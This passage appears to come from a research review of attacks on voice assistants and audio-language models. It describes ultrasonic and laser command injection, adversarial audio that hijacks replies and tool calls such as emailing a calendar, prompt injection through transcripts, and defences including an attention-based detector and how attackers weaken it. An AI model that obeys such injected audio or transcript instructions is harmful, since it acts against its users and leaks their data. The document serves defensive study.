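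Song and Mittal reported somewhat longer distances in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), reaching an Android phone from more than three metres and an Echo from more than two. Turning up the volume increases the range only to a point, because loudspeakers are non-linear too. A loudspeaker driven hard enough starts to turn the ultrasound back into speech that people in the room can hear. Roy and colleagues reduced this leakage in 2018 by splitting the signal between 61 loudspeakers, but the remaining leakage still limited their range to 7.6 metres in open space.

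### Light Commands

Walls and windows weaken ultrasound, but light passes easily through glass, and a laser beam spreads very little. Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020), in *Light Commands*, varied the brightness of a laser in step with recorded speech and pointed it at the microphone openings of 17 devices, all of which responded. At 5 milliwatts, the legal limit for a consumer laser pointer in the United States, a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus recognised the commands from 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor. Phones and tablets were harder targets, with a range of 5 to 20 metres even at 60 milliwatts.

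For these figures, a device had to recognise four different commands three times in a row. Beyond that range, recognition dropped quickly. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres.

In the corridor, the devices' microphones faced the laser. The researchers also tried a harder setup, aiming the laser from a bell tower 75 metres away at a Google Home standing upright on a fourth-floor window sill. The command got through a closed double-glazed window.

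Most of these devices contain MEMS microphones, tiny mechanical structures etched on a chip. A membrane about a thousandth of a millimetre thick sits next to a fixed plate. Sound moves the membrane, which changes the gap, and a second chip converts that change into a voltage.

Cyr, Sumaria and colleagues (2025), in *How Lasers Exploit Photoacoustic and Photoelectric Phenomena to Inject Signals*, found that light affects this structure in three ways. It heats the membrane, which bends because its materials expand by different amounts. The warm membrane also heats the air beside it, which expands and pushes the membrane. Both effects rise and fall with the laser's brightness, so the membrane vibrates in time with the recorded speech. Light that reaches the second chip also creates an electric current there, which the circuit handles like a signal from the membrane, even if the membrane has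 not moved.

The researchers separated the three effects by using lasers of different colours and by putting the microphones in a vacuum chamber, where there is little air to expand. With a blue laser, heated air was the main cause of the signal in seven of eight microphones. Infrared light passes through the membrane more easily and reaches the chip. In six of the eight microphones, the current it created in the chip produced a signal 2 to 100 times as strong as the heating effects did.

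A laser's brightness already varies at the frequencies of speech, so a laser command does not depend on the squared term. When Sugawara and colleagues sent a 1,000 Hz tone by laser, it arrived without noticeable distortion. A detector that looks for the 800 Hz trace of an ultrasonic attack would therefore probably miss a laser attack.

Once a command had reached the microphone, few other barriers remained. Smart speakers blocked purchases by unfamiliar voices but let them unlock doors. Phones and tablets checked the owner's voice only in the wake phrase, so a different voice could give the command that followed. For each of the four phones and tablets, the researchers also found a stock synthetic voice that passed this check as the woman whose voice they had registered. Some locks asked for a spoken PIN, but a smart lock made by August did not limit wrong guesses at the time. At 13 seconds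 a guess, trying every four-digit code would have taken about 36 hours.

### Tabletops and ordinary loudspeakers

In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) sent ultrasound through a table instead of through air. They attached a small vibrating disc to the underside, and the vibrations travelled through the tabletop to a phone lying on it, so the transmitter didn't need a clear path to the phone. They made the assistant's replies very quiet and picked them up with a hidden microphone under the table. This let them hold a conversation with the phone and, for example, have it read out a passcode from a text message.

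Scientific American's *Ultrasonic Attack Device Hacks Phones through Solid Objects* reports that the attack worked on 17 phone models, from makers including Apple, Google and Samsung. Schneier on Security's *Hacking Voice Assistants with Ultrasonic Waves* (2020) gives its range as 43 cm, while The Hacker News (2020) gives up to 30 feet, or about nine metres. The type of table may explain some of the gap, since Schneier on Security mentions glass and wood and Scientific American mentions a metal top.

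All these attacks needed an attacker, or a device the attacker had planted, within range or in sight of the target. NUIT, published in 2023, relaxed this requirement. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, credit it with moving the hidden speech down to near-ultrasound, frequencies around the upper limit of human hearing, which ordinary loudspeakers can play. An attacker could then hide a command in a video the victim chose to watch. Zhang and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2017, but most consumer equipment of the time could not play their signals well.

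### Sirens' Whisper

Earlier attacks needed only a few recognisable words. Systems built on language models accept long and detailed requests, but distortion that leaves a short command intact may ruin a paragraph. In *Sirens' Whisper*, from March 2026, Ling and colleagues tried to deliver long passages of hidden speech. They played test tones through ordinary loudspeakers, recorded them with ordinary microphones, measured how each tone changed, and averaged the results over several devices and settings. They then altered the speech to roughly cancel the expected distortion before sending it at 17 to 22 kHz.

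In the main set-up, an iPhone 14 Pro recorded the sound from one metre away, and a cloud speech recogniser transcribed the recording for a language model. Two audio-language models, GLM-4-Voice and Qwen-Omni-Turbo, took the recovered speech directly. The hidden speech consisted of jailbreak prompts, and the researchers measured whether a model complied with a harmful request in its reply. They did not test whether a voice agent would make a tool call.

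The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words, is the best measure of delivery. It stayed between 2 and 4 per cent with background noise at 50 or 60 decibels. Compliance scores also depend on the prompts, so changes between settings are more informative than the scores themselves. Grok-4, which newer Grok models have since replaced, scored 0.78 out of 1 at one metre and 0.76 at four metres. Its score fell to 0.70 when the loudspeaker stood at a right angle to the microphone, and to 0.68 when a Redmi Note 12 made the recording.

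Distance made surprisingly little difference. In open air, ultrasound at four metres has a quarter of its amplitude at one metre. The microphone squares the amplitude, so the recovered speech should be a sixteenth as strong. Reflections from walls would make up some of the loss. But the ultrasound was only about 70 decibels one metre from the loudspeaker, whereas the Apple Watch in the DolphinAttack tests needed more than 106 decibels to recognise every command. Altering the speech in advance can correct distortion but cannot restore lost loudness.

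The published formula for the transmitted signal also has no separate term for a steady carrier, and under the square law the original speech would not return without one. The real signal may have included a carrier, or some other effect may have contributed. To prevent misuse, Ling and colleagues have withheld the code that generates the signal, which is reasonable but makes it harder to check either explanation.

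The evidence that adults cannot hear the signal is stronger. Thirty-two volunteers sat about a metre from a loudspeaker and compared background recordings with and without hidden speech. They identified the recordings correctly between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. But the youngest volunteer was 21, and a child might hear a signal that adults do not. Zhang and colleagues had avoided the range from 18 to 20 kHz because children can hear it.

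### Blocking and detecting the signal

Wang and colleagues note that such attacks depend on the transmitter, the target device, calibration and delivery conditions. Some simple precautions can therefore help. Keeping a smart speaker out of sight of the windows protects it from a laser outside the house. According to SciTechDaily, a tablecloth helps against SurfingAttack because soft woven fabric transmits vibrations poorly from the table to the phone.

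The most direct defence against ultrasound is a microphone that does not respond to it. A filter works only if it comes before the non-linear part of the circuit, since a later filter receives speech that is already in the audible range. Hardware can make a large difference. The iPhone 6 Plus woke only from 2 cm away and recognised none of the DolphinAttack commands. Apple may not have intended this resistance, as the later iPhone 6s and 7 Plus recognised the commands.

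Near-ultrasound is harder to exclude because manufacturers design microphones to capture frequencies up to 20 kHz. A device used only for speech could have a lower cutoff, since many recognisers use nothing above 8 kHz. On a phone that also records music, a lower cutoff would remove high frequencies from the recordings.

Zhang and colleagues suggest another circuit that would detect modulated ultrasound before the filter removes it, recover the hidden speech and subtract that from the signal. Ordinary speech should pass through unchanged, since it has no matching copy in the ultrasonic range.

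Software can look for the traces instead. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on ten recordings of a wake phrase, half of them recovered from ultrasound, and tested it on 14 more. It classified all 14 correctly, but only seven were attacks. A detector that missed one attack in three would still have about a 6 per cent chance of catching all seven. The recordings also came from only two speech generators.

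A related method compares the recovered speech with any high-frequency sound left in the recording, because the two should rise and fall together in an attack. Ling and colleagues found enough of this sound for this comparison in recordings from the Redmi Note 12, but the iPhone 14 Pro and a Hikvision microphone had filtered it out. Such filtering is the only measure their tests confirmed in fairly recent products. It did not stop the attack, because the speech had already formed before the filter acted, and it removed evidence that a detector could have used. Traces in the audible range survive the filter, but Ling and colleagues' advance correction is meant to reduce those too. Trace detection remains a research proposal, with no confirmed use in a phone or smart speaker on sale.

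Laser attacks require different defences. Some microphone makers cover the second chip with opaque resin, though Sugawara and colleagues did not find this common in smart speakers. The resin prevents light from creating a current in the chip, but light can still heat the membrane. When Sugawara's team covered the chip of an opened microphone with opaque epoxy, a laser aimed at the membrane still produced a signal. A barrier in front of the microphone's opening protects both parts, because sound can bend around it and light cannot. Thin fabric is not enough, since it did not protect the cloth-covered Google Home Mini. In 2025 Cyr and colleagues still recommended such barriers for future designs, along with better resin coverage and small light or temperature sensors, which suggests that these were not yet standard.

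A smart speaker could also detect a laser by comparing the signals from its microphones, since a voice in the room reaches all of them while a narrow beam hits only one. None of the devices Sugawara and colleagues tested made this check, and a beam wide enough to cover every microphone could defeat it. *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) proposes a classifier that would need only one microphone, because it recognises a laser from the marks it leaves on the signal.

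## Instructions hidden in ordinary recordings

Ultrasonic and laser attacks exploit the microphone. An attacker can also exploit the model that processes the audio, by hiding an adversarial perturbation in an ordinary recording. People hear the same meeting or song, but the model produces words the attacker chose. The attacker needs no equipment near the victim, because the victim gives the recording to the model, for example by asking an agent to summarise a podcast.

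### Computing the change

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, which a model turns into probabilities for pieces of text. Anyone with a copy of the model can calculate how a tiny change to each number would affect the probability of a particular output. Developers use the same kind of calculation to adjust the model during training. An attacker can use it to adjust the recording instead, so that the chosen output becomes more likely.

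Let x be the original recording, δ the change, r the user's request, M the model and t the output that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the δ that achieves

minimum of L(M(x + δ, r), t), subject to size(δ) ≤ ε

The loss L measures how far the model is from producing t. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives t, so it is about 6.9 when that probability is one in a thousand and about 0.1 when it is 90 per cent. The limit ε keeps the change quiet. The attacker starts with the original recording, moves every number in it slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

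A quiet change to a recording can have a large effect because it can combine many small adjustments. Fifteen seconds of speech, sampled 16,000 times a second, contains 240,000 samples, and the attacker can adjust each one to make the model more likely to produce the output they want. Random noise of the same loudness has much less effect because the effects of its changes mostly cancel out.

### From speech recognisers to chatbots

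Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser from Mozilla. They took 100 recordings of people talking and chose ten wrong transcripts for each. In every case, they found a sound that, when added to the recording, made DeepSpeech produce exactly the chosen transcript. On average the added sound was 31 decibels quieter than the speech, roughly the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as a sentence, or leave speech out of the transcript, which took the smallest change of the three attacks.

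These perturbations stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone. Random noise too faint to affect the transcript of a normal recording could also break them. Carlini and Wagner could make a perturbation survive MP3 compression, but it had to be about 15 decibels louder. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) says that CommanderSong, another attack from 2018, worked over the air, but that its creators tested it only on music clips.

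An attack on a speech recogniser leaves false words in the transcript, where other software can check them, but an attacker can target an audio-language model's reply directly.

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, tried to use recordings to inject instructions into PandaGPT, an open chatbot that accepts sound and images. Adding a spoken instruction to the recording did not work, and neither did altering the sound until the model represented it in the same way as a written instruction. PandaGPT's encoder converts a whole recording into a list of numbers the same size as the list for a single text token, which leaves little room for a sentence.

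The attack succeeded by targeting the chatbot's first reply. A chatbot receives the earlier conversation again at each turn, so its first reply becomes part of the input for later ones. The perturbation made the first reply include the attacker's instruction, worded as if the chatbot had decided to follow it, and later replies did follow it. The perturbation had to control only a sentence or two, because the instruction then stayed in the conversation. In one example, the hidden instruction was to mention Italy, and the chatbot did so while still answering questions about the sound.

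Bagdasaryan and colleagues presented a few examples but no success rates. They did not limit the size of the perturbation, and the user could read the instruction in the chatbot's first reply. But they pointed out that an attacker can reach even a chatbot with no internet access by emailing the user a clip and waiting for the user to ask the chatbot about it.

### Three obstacles

Chen and colleagues developed this idea into AudioHijack, published in April 2026. Their attack also controls the start of the reply, but the recording has to sound normal, and the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. To misuse a tool, the attacker can force the model to begin with the tool call itself or with a sentence agreeing to the action, after which the model writes the call.

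The first obstacle was that some models convert sound into discrete tokens. Such a model compares each short stretch of sound with a fixed list of entries and keeps only the number of the closest one. A tiny change to the sound usually leaves the closest entry the same, so the output doesn't change and the attacker can't tell how to adjust the sound. AudioHijack estimates the adjustment by temporarily replacing the single choice with a weighted blend of entries, which changes smoothly as the sound changes. The model still receives ordinary tokens when it produces its reply.

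The attack worked well on GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, which have more than 16,300 audio tokens each. It worked much less well on SpeechGPT, which has only 1,000, with average success between 15 and 42 per cent depending on the misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the small vocabulary, which gives the attacker fewer outputs to aim for. That is plausible, but SpeechGPT dates from 2023 and differs from the other two models in many ways, so its result is weak evidence that a smaller vocabulary would protect a newer model.

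The second obstacle was the user's request, which the attacker cannot see. A perturbation computed for "what language is this?" may fail when the user asks for a summary. Chen and colleagues therefore minimised the average loss over 100 example requests, some written and some spoken, and tested the result on 100 others. On Voxtral-Mini, perturbations computed for a single request succeeded on new requests in 18 to 65 per cent of trials, depending on the misbehaviour, while those computed for many requests succeeded in more than 77 per cent.

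Chen and colleagues also tried to control the model's attention. Before a language model produces each new token, it gives a weight to every earlier token, including those of the request and the recording. The weights add up to one, so the recording can gain weight only if other tokens lose it. When a perturbation failed on a new request, they found that weight had shifted from the recording to the request. The altered audio can affect the reply only through the weight it receives. When that weight is high, the wording of the request makes less difference, so a perturbation computed for one set of requests is more likely to work on another.

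AudioHijack therefore adds a penalty whenever the recording's share of attention falls below a set level. The penalty raised the success rate by 11 to 33 percentage points for perturbations computed on a single request, but by only 1 to 14 points for those computed on many. The second gain is smaller because using many requests already shifts attention towards the recording.

The third obstacle was audibility. A perturbation strong enough to control replies to many different requests can sound like electronic noise when the attacker adds it to a recording. AudioHijack instead passes the recording through a series of short filters that imitate the echo of a room. It starts from a real room's echo and adjusts the filters until the recording produces the target reply. The result sounds like the same recording made in a different room. Most recordings contain some echo, so listeners have little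 reason to be suspicious.

The altered speech scored 3.16 on a standard computed measure of speech quality that runs to about 4.5, while the better of two methods that add noise scored 2.23. However, the comparison used a copy of the original with natural echo already added, so the scores leave out the effect of the echo itself. The study also had no human listeners, so its evidence that people would not notice the change is weaker than the evidence from Ling and colleagues' listening test for near-ultrasound. The title of CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* overstates the attack, because the user can hear the whole recording and the attacker only hopes they won't notice anything wrong with it.

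### What the models did

Chen and colleagues tested 13 open models: SpeechGPT, GLM-4-Voice, VITA-Audio, Llama-Omni, Llama-Omni2, SALMONN, Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio, Gemma-3n, Ultravox-v5, Phi-4-Multimodal, Voxtral-Mini and Kimi-Audio. These models are fairly small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and some now have successors, such as Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni-Flash.

The six kinds of misbehaviour were claiming not to hear the recording, refusing the user's request, stating a falsehood, passing on a malicious link, adopting a strange persona and misusing a tool. For each target reply, the researchers altered a 15-second clip and paired it with 100 requests they had not used to compute the change.

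The five kinds that did not involve tools accounted for 13,000 trials. Three language models judged whether the misbehaviour had occurred, and average success ranged from 84 to 94 per cent. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni resisted falsehoods somewhat better than the others because they were more likely to correct the false statement later in their replies, so an attacker who controls the start of a reply does not always control the rest.

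Only Ultravox-v5, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini could call tools. The researchers gave them functions for searching the web, downloading a file, reading a calendar and sending an email. An attempt succeeded only if the model made a valid call with the right details. Average success rates ranged from 96 per cent for one version of the web search to 79 per cent for reading the calendar and emailing its contents to a stranger. Both ends of the study's headline range therefore come from these three models.

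Voxtral-Mini completed the calendar attack in only 59 per cent of trials, mainly because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. The attacker could not control the user's answer, so even this unplanned question could interrupt the attack.

Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, and developers can adjust the amount. On Voxtral-Mini, more randomness made the attack less reliable, especially for tool calls, which need an exact format. But the attack's success rate stayed above 60 per cent even at a setting almost twice the default. More randomness would also make the agent's legitimate tool calls less reliable, so it is not an attractive defence.

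### Fifteen seconds in a ten-minute recording

Real recordings are often much longer than 15 seconds. In a long one, the model's attention is split among the altered section, the user's request and all the unaltered sound. Chen and colleagues tested this on one- to ten-minute recordings of company earnings calls. They altered only 15 seconds of each, aiming to make Gemma-3n respond that it could not hear the audio.

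| Length of recording (minutes) | Altered section (seconds) | Share of recording altered (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 25.0 | 97 |
| 3 | 15 | 8.3 | 85 |
| 5 | 15 | 5.0 | 76 |
| 7 | 15 | 3.6 | 73 |
| 9 | 15 | 2.8 | 63 |
| 10 | 15 | 2.5 | 58 |
| 10 | 30 | 5.0 | 89 |

Between the first and sixth rows, the altered share fell by nine tenths, but success fell by only about two fifths. The perturbation must therefore have had far more influence than its length would suggest, which fits an attack designed to attract attention.

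Doubling the altered section to 30 seconds raised the success rate in the ten-minute recording back to 89 per cent. That is the same share of the recording as 15 seconds in five minutes, where the success rate was only 76 per cent. The amount of altered sound therefore seems to matter as well as its share, perhaps because a longer section gives the attacker more numbers to adjust, though there were too few conditions to confirm this explanation.

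The test used the smallest of the 13 models and one of the easier misbehaviours. Using a ten-minute recording to make an agent email a calendar might be considerably harder. The researchers stopped at ten minutes because they were running out of memory on their two graphics cards, so the results don't show what would happen in an hour-long meeting. Computing time was less of a problem, rising from 32 minutes for the shortest recording to 107 for the longest.

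Splitting long recordings into short pieces to save memory could help an attacker, because the piece with the altered section would contain much less ordinary sound to compete with it.

### Commercial agents and closed models

Companies often keep their models' parameters private, but some publish a version of the model they sell, or a close relative, and an attacker can use it to compute the perturbation. Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on the open Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, then sent the altered recordings to three commercial services. Two of the services, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral Mini, are close relatives of the open models. The third, Mistral's Voxtral Small, has the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini but a different, much larger language model.

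| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal, Microsoft (%) | Voxtral Mini, Mistral (%) | Voxtral Small, Mistral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming not to hear the recording | 88 | 97 | 57 |
| Refusing the request | 98 | 93 | 65 |
| Stating a falsehood | 83 | 55 | 37 |
| Passing on a malicious link | 67 | 52 | 14 |
| Adopting a persona | 53 | 71 | 55 |
| Misusing a tool | 58 | 65 | 41 |

Success rates range from 14 to 98 per cent. Attacks were least successful on Voxtral Small, particularly for the malicious link, where one wrong character can break the address. Tool misuse still succeeded in 41 per cent of trials on Voxtral Small, even though the attacker had never used its language model.

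For each misbehaviour, the researchers calculated these percentages from 50 trials that had already succeeded on the local model. An attacker could similarly discard recordings that fail on a local model. But each trial also includes a user's request, which an attacker can't choose. If the selection favoured easy requests, the percentages are somewhat too high for a real attack.

Chen and colleagues supplied the tools themselves, so their tests covered commercial models but not finished consumer products with their own permissions and checks. They told both companies about the weakness and gave them examples.

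The Voxtral Small result suggests that a shared encoder can expose a model even when its language model is private. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) focuses on the encoder. Models often share encoders, and SALMONN, Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio all use ones based on Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser. A company that builds a private voice agent on a public encoder may therefore give attackers part of what they need to attack it.

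Chen and colleagues did not test a closed model from OpenAI or Google, and they acknowledge that their attack carries over poorly between model families. Their results do not show that leading closed models such as GPT-Live-1 and Gemini 3.8 Live are vulnerable, but a version of the attack designed for those models might still work.

### Sending a file and playing a sound

Chen and colleagues gave the models audio files in all their tests, including the commercial ones. This is realistic for an agent that summarises uploaded recordings or fetches voice messages from a chat application. But the tests provide little evidence about whether the attack would work if someone played the altered recording near a smart speaker. The loudspeaker, room and microphone would all change the sound. The room would also add its own echo, and AudioHijack depends on small details of the echo in the recording.

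In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) tested an attack played through the air. They computed a four-second noise intended to make Qwen2-Audio output a chosen phrase. They played the noise on a laptop, recorded it with an iPhone 15, and gave the recording to the model.

A noise computed in the usual way never worked once it had travelled through the room. The researchers then varied the noise randomly during the calculation, shifting it in time, adding other noise and removing some frequencies, so that the final version would tolerate similar changes in the room. With all three kinds of variation, the model produced the chosen phrase in all ten attempts. It still produced a wake phrase every time when an added instruction told it to ignore background noise.

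This is good evidence that a perturbation can survive a loudspeaker and a microphone, but the task was easier than AudioHijack's. The sound was a burst of noise, so the attacker did not have to preserve a meeting or a song. The file tests had no user request to compete with it, and the over-the-air tests appear to have followed the same design. The ten attempts differed because of randomness in the model's replies, so they may all have used the same recording. The paper does not report the distance between the laptop and the phone.

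The model also only had to write the phrase. It had no tools, so it could not carry out a command about a calendar. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out wake-word detectors and password checks.

They had more direct success at disrupting speech recognition. In tests with 2,000 speech files, random noise gave a word error rate of 21 per cent, measured against the model's transcripts of clean speech. A perturbation with the same maximum loudness gave 55 per cent. The perturbation also disrupted recognition more than random noise did in a smaller test through the air. Making an agent useless is much easier for an attacker than getting it to make a particular tool call.

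### Warnings and self-review

Voice separation helped against Liu and colleagues' overlapping commands, but it does not apply to AudioHijack, which adds no second voice. Chen and colleagues adapted several other defences, mostly from work on written prompt injection or speech recognisers.

They first added a warning to the model's instructions. It explained audio prompt injection, gave a harmless and a malicious example, and told the model to ignore hidden commands. On Voxtral-Mini, the warning lowered attack success by less than seven percentage points for four of the six misbehaviours. It lowered success more for the other two, refusals and malicious links. The weak result is understandable, since the warning is only more text in the model's input, and the recording is designed to draw the model's attention away from the rest of that input.

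Next, they asked the model to compare its reply with the user's request and report any sign of injected instructions. This self-review caught only 28 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of harmless recordings. It worked better when the reply was openly malicious, but it almost always missed replies in which the model refused the request or claimed not to hear anything. These replies look like ordinary failures, so a user would also have trouble recognising them as attacks.

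### Disturbing the sound

Slight changes to a recording often stop a perturbation from working, so a developer can alter every recording in the hope of disabling any perturbation it contains. A detector can instead run the model on each recording with and without the change, and flag the recording if the output differs too much.

Sadasivan and colleagues tested the first use on a noise that made Qwen2-Audio produce a wake phrase. The results depended on whether the noise had travelled through the air:

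| Treatment | Success as an original file (%) | Success after playback and recording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 100 | 100 |
| Sample rate changed by a fifth | 100 | 0 |
| Strongest noise reduction | 70 | 0 |
| Weaker noise reduction | 100 | 100 |
| EnCodec, highest-quality setting | 50 | 0 |
| EnCodec, other settings | 0 | 0 |

EnCodec, a neural network that compresses sound and rebuilds it, was the most effective treatment, probably because it keeps what matters to a listener and loses some of the fine detail on which the perturbation depends. The recorded noise was easier to disrupt than the original file, perhaps because the room had already distorted it and little further change was needed to stop it working.

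Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about a treatment can account for it when computing the noise. Their experiments support this, since shifting the noise in time stopped it from working unless it had been computed with such shifts. A fixed treatment may therefore stop existing recordings but not an attacker who expects it.

Chen and colleagues tested the second use, detection. In one version they hid some of the audio tokens and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. The equal error rate was between 21 and 36 per cent. Even at 21 per cent, the method would wrongly flag about one harmless recording in five.

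Chen and colleagues also tried WaveGuard, a detector that other researchers designed for speech recognisers. It alters the signal, for example by filtering it or changing its sample rate. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless recording. WaveGuard stayed below 0.6, while guessing would score 0.5. Chen and colleagues think such alterations fail to remove the echo-like changes.

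The two studies do not contradict each other, because one tested whether a disturbance stops a noise burst and the other tested whether it reveals an altered echo. Chen and colleagues did not try EnCodec, so their results do not show whether compression would stop AudioHijack.

### Monitoring attention

The most successful detector used the mechanism that lets AudioHijack work on new requests. For each reply, Chen and colleagues measured how much attention the model gave to the recording and to the user's request, in every part of the network that computes attention. They then trained a simple classifier on the differences between the two. The classifier caught 93 per cent of attacks, and 98 per cent of its alarms were correct.

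As with Liu and colleagues' filter, the second figure would be much lower where attacks are rare. If half the test recordings were attacks, that figure implies that the detector wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of the harmless ones. With one attack in a thousand recordings, only about one alarm in 21 would be real. That could be acceptable if an alarm only removed the agent's access to tools for that recording, but less so if the agent refused to process the recording at all.

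Attackers can also adapt. Chen and colleagues made their attack less conspicuous by lowering the level of attention it required. The detector then caught only 69 per cent of attacks, while attack success fell by at most ten percentage points. If the original attack works 90 per cent of the time, and detection and success are independent, about 6 per cent of original attempts would both work and escape detection (0.90 × 0.07), compared with at least about 25 per cent of adapted attempts (0.80 × 0.31).

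This was a mild adaptation, because the researchers changed only one setting. An attacker with a copy of the detector could go further and add a term to the loss that trains the perturbation to avoid detection. Attention monitoring also requires access to the model's internals while it runs. A company that hosts its own open model has that access, but a developer who rents a closed model usually receives only its output and would have to rely on the provider for monitoring.

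## Instructions that reach an agent through transcripts

Any language model can read an instruction in a transcript, so an attacker doesn't have to tailor it to a particular model, as they would a hidden perturbation. The instruction may come from a visitor speaking in a meeting, the person who wrote a video's captions, or a speech recogniser that someone has tampered with.

### What the text leaves out

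Suppose Priya has a meeting assistant that transcribes her calls and can send email. After a call with a supplier, it holds this text:

> The new delivery dates look fine. Before we finish, send the full price list to everyone on the call. Let's come back to that next week. Good, I'll write up the notes.

Sam, who works for the supplier, said the second sentence to Priya, and she put him off in the third. But the second sentence would look the same in the transcript if Priya had been telling the assistant to send the list, or reading aloud from one of Sam's emails. People on the call could tell these cases apart by the voice, and often by the change of tone when someone quotes. The assistant has only the words, so it could send the price list to the wrong people even though Sam meant no harm.

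The transcript also omits where each voice came from. If a device has two microphones 7 cm apart, sound from one side reaches the nearer one about 0.2 milliseconds before it reaches the other, or roughly three samples at 16,000 samples a second. Plain text leaves out both this delay and the loudness of the sound, which together can help to distinguish a person at the desk from a television across the room.

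Diarisation can restore the speakers' names, with some mistakes. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) describes a simple rule that assigns each word to the speaker whose stretch of sound overlaps it most. Suppose the software estimates that Priya, the user, spoke until 12.4 seconds into the call and that Sam, a visitor, started at 12.1. The recogniser places a "yes" between 12.0 and 12.4 seconds. The word overlaps Priya's stretch by 0.4 seconds and Sam's by 0.3, so the rule assigns it to Priya. If Sam said it, a timing error of a tenth of a second has caused the transcript to record his answer as Priya's consent.

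Such moments are common in meetings, and *Speaker-Reasoner* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists overlapping speech and rapid turn-taking among the remaining problems for speech models. Speaker labels may also change if the software processes the same recording twice. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) quotes the transcription company AssemblyAI describing its own speaker labelling as "not fully deterministic".

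Even if the transcript named every speaker correctly, it would not show whom Sam was addressing. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) cites a test on recorded three-person conversations in which GPT-4o identified the addressee 80.9 per cent of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 80.6 per cent. Newer models may do better, but that result gives little reason to rely on a language model to identify the addressee.

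### Where agents read transcripts

Many meeting assistants produce to-do lists, so they have to look for requests in what other people say. *OSynth* (2026), an evaluation of such assistants, prompts the model to list every action item in the meeting. In its fuller configurations, the context also includes the assistant's summaries and action items from earlier meetings, and a digest of recent emails. If the assistant wrongly records Sam's remark as a task on Monday, the model may receive it again on Friday, this time in the assistant's own notes.

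*Speak for Me* (2026) describes agents that attend meetings in the user's place. A language model prepares each agent by searching the user's lines in past transcripts for requests they intend to make and commitments they have taken on. If diarisation had attributed Sam's sentence to Priya, her agent might repeat the request aloud in her name.

An application can treat the whole transcript of a stranger's voicemail, a podcast or a captioned video as outside material without recognising any voice, because none of the words come from the user. A meeting transcript is harder to handle in this respect because it mixes the user's words with everyone else's. When someone talks directly to a voice agent, the application usually treats the entire transcript as the user's request.

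### Demonstrations and real cases

In the clearest demonstration, from May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger added instructions to the end of the transcript of one of his own YouTube videos and asked ChatGPT to summarise the video through a plugin. ChatGPT adopted a new persona and made jokes, according to Embrace the Red's *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*. Willison, in a post of the same title, identified the plugin as VoxScript and called this the first attack on a ChatGPT plugin he had seen in the wild.

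Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* reported that the attack worked about one time in five, and only for jokes and song lyrics. A second plugin, Video Insights, never followed the instructions. Rehberger does not speak the instructions in the video, so the attack came only through text that accompanied the recording. None of the three accounts includes a response from OpenAI or VoxScript's maker. The model involved, GPT-4, is now several generations old.

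There is less public evidence for meetings. PromptArmor's *Granola AI Security Risks and Remediations* (2026) names meeting content as one of the main ways an injected instruction could reach Granola, a notetaking product. PromptArmor, a security company, found that Granola's mobile app would load images from web addresses in the model's output. An injected instruction could make the model put private data into such an address, and loading the image would send the data to the attacker. PromptArmor rated the risk as low because the mobile app handled mostly trusted material. The company did not report an attack through speech. Granola promised a fix for the week of 23 March 2026.

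In other demonstrations, transcripts were the attacker's target. PromptArmor's *Attacker Takes Over Zoom AI* describes a malicious add-on that took control of ZoomMate, Zoom's agent, and copied out meeting transcripts and messages. An email containing a hidden instruction could have started the same attack. PromptArmor did not report a flaw to Zoom, because the agent's unrestricted internet access appeared to be intentional. HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) describes an assistant that writes up medical consultations. Hidden instructions in imported patient records could expose two weeks of conversations between doctors and patients. HiddenLayer sells protection against such attacks. It does not name the assistant or report its maker's response, so outsiders cannot easily check the account.

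SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) showed that an attacker could misdirect Gemini's voice assistant using only text, sent through WhatsApp, Slack or SMS notifications. SafeBreach reported the problem to Google in August 2025, and Google patched it in mid-November by improving its content classifiers, according to SecurityWeek.

No one seems to have publicly demonstrated this kind of attack through voicemail or a podcast. In *For Prompt Injection, Press 1*, at the DEF CON 34 hacking conference, Willie Zhang presented a tool that phones voice agents and speaks scripted attacks to them. The abstract gives no success rates. Since the caller is also the agent's user, most of these attacks are closer to jailbreaking than to voice injection.

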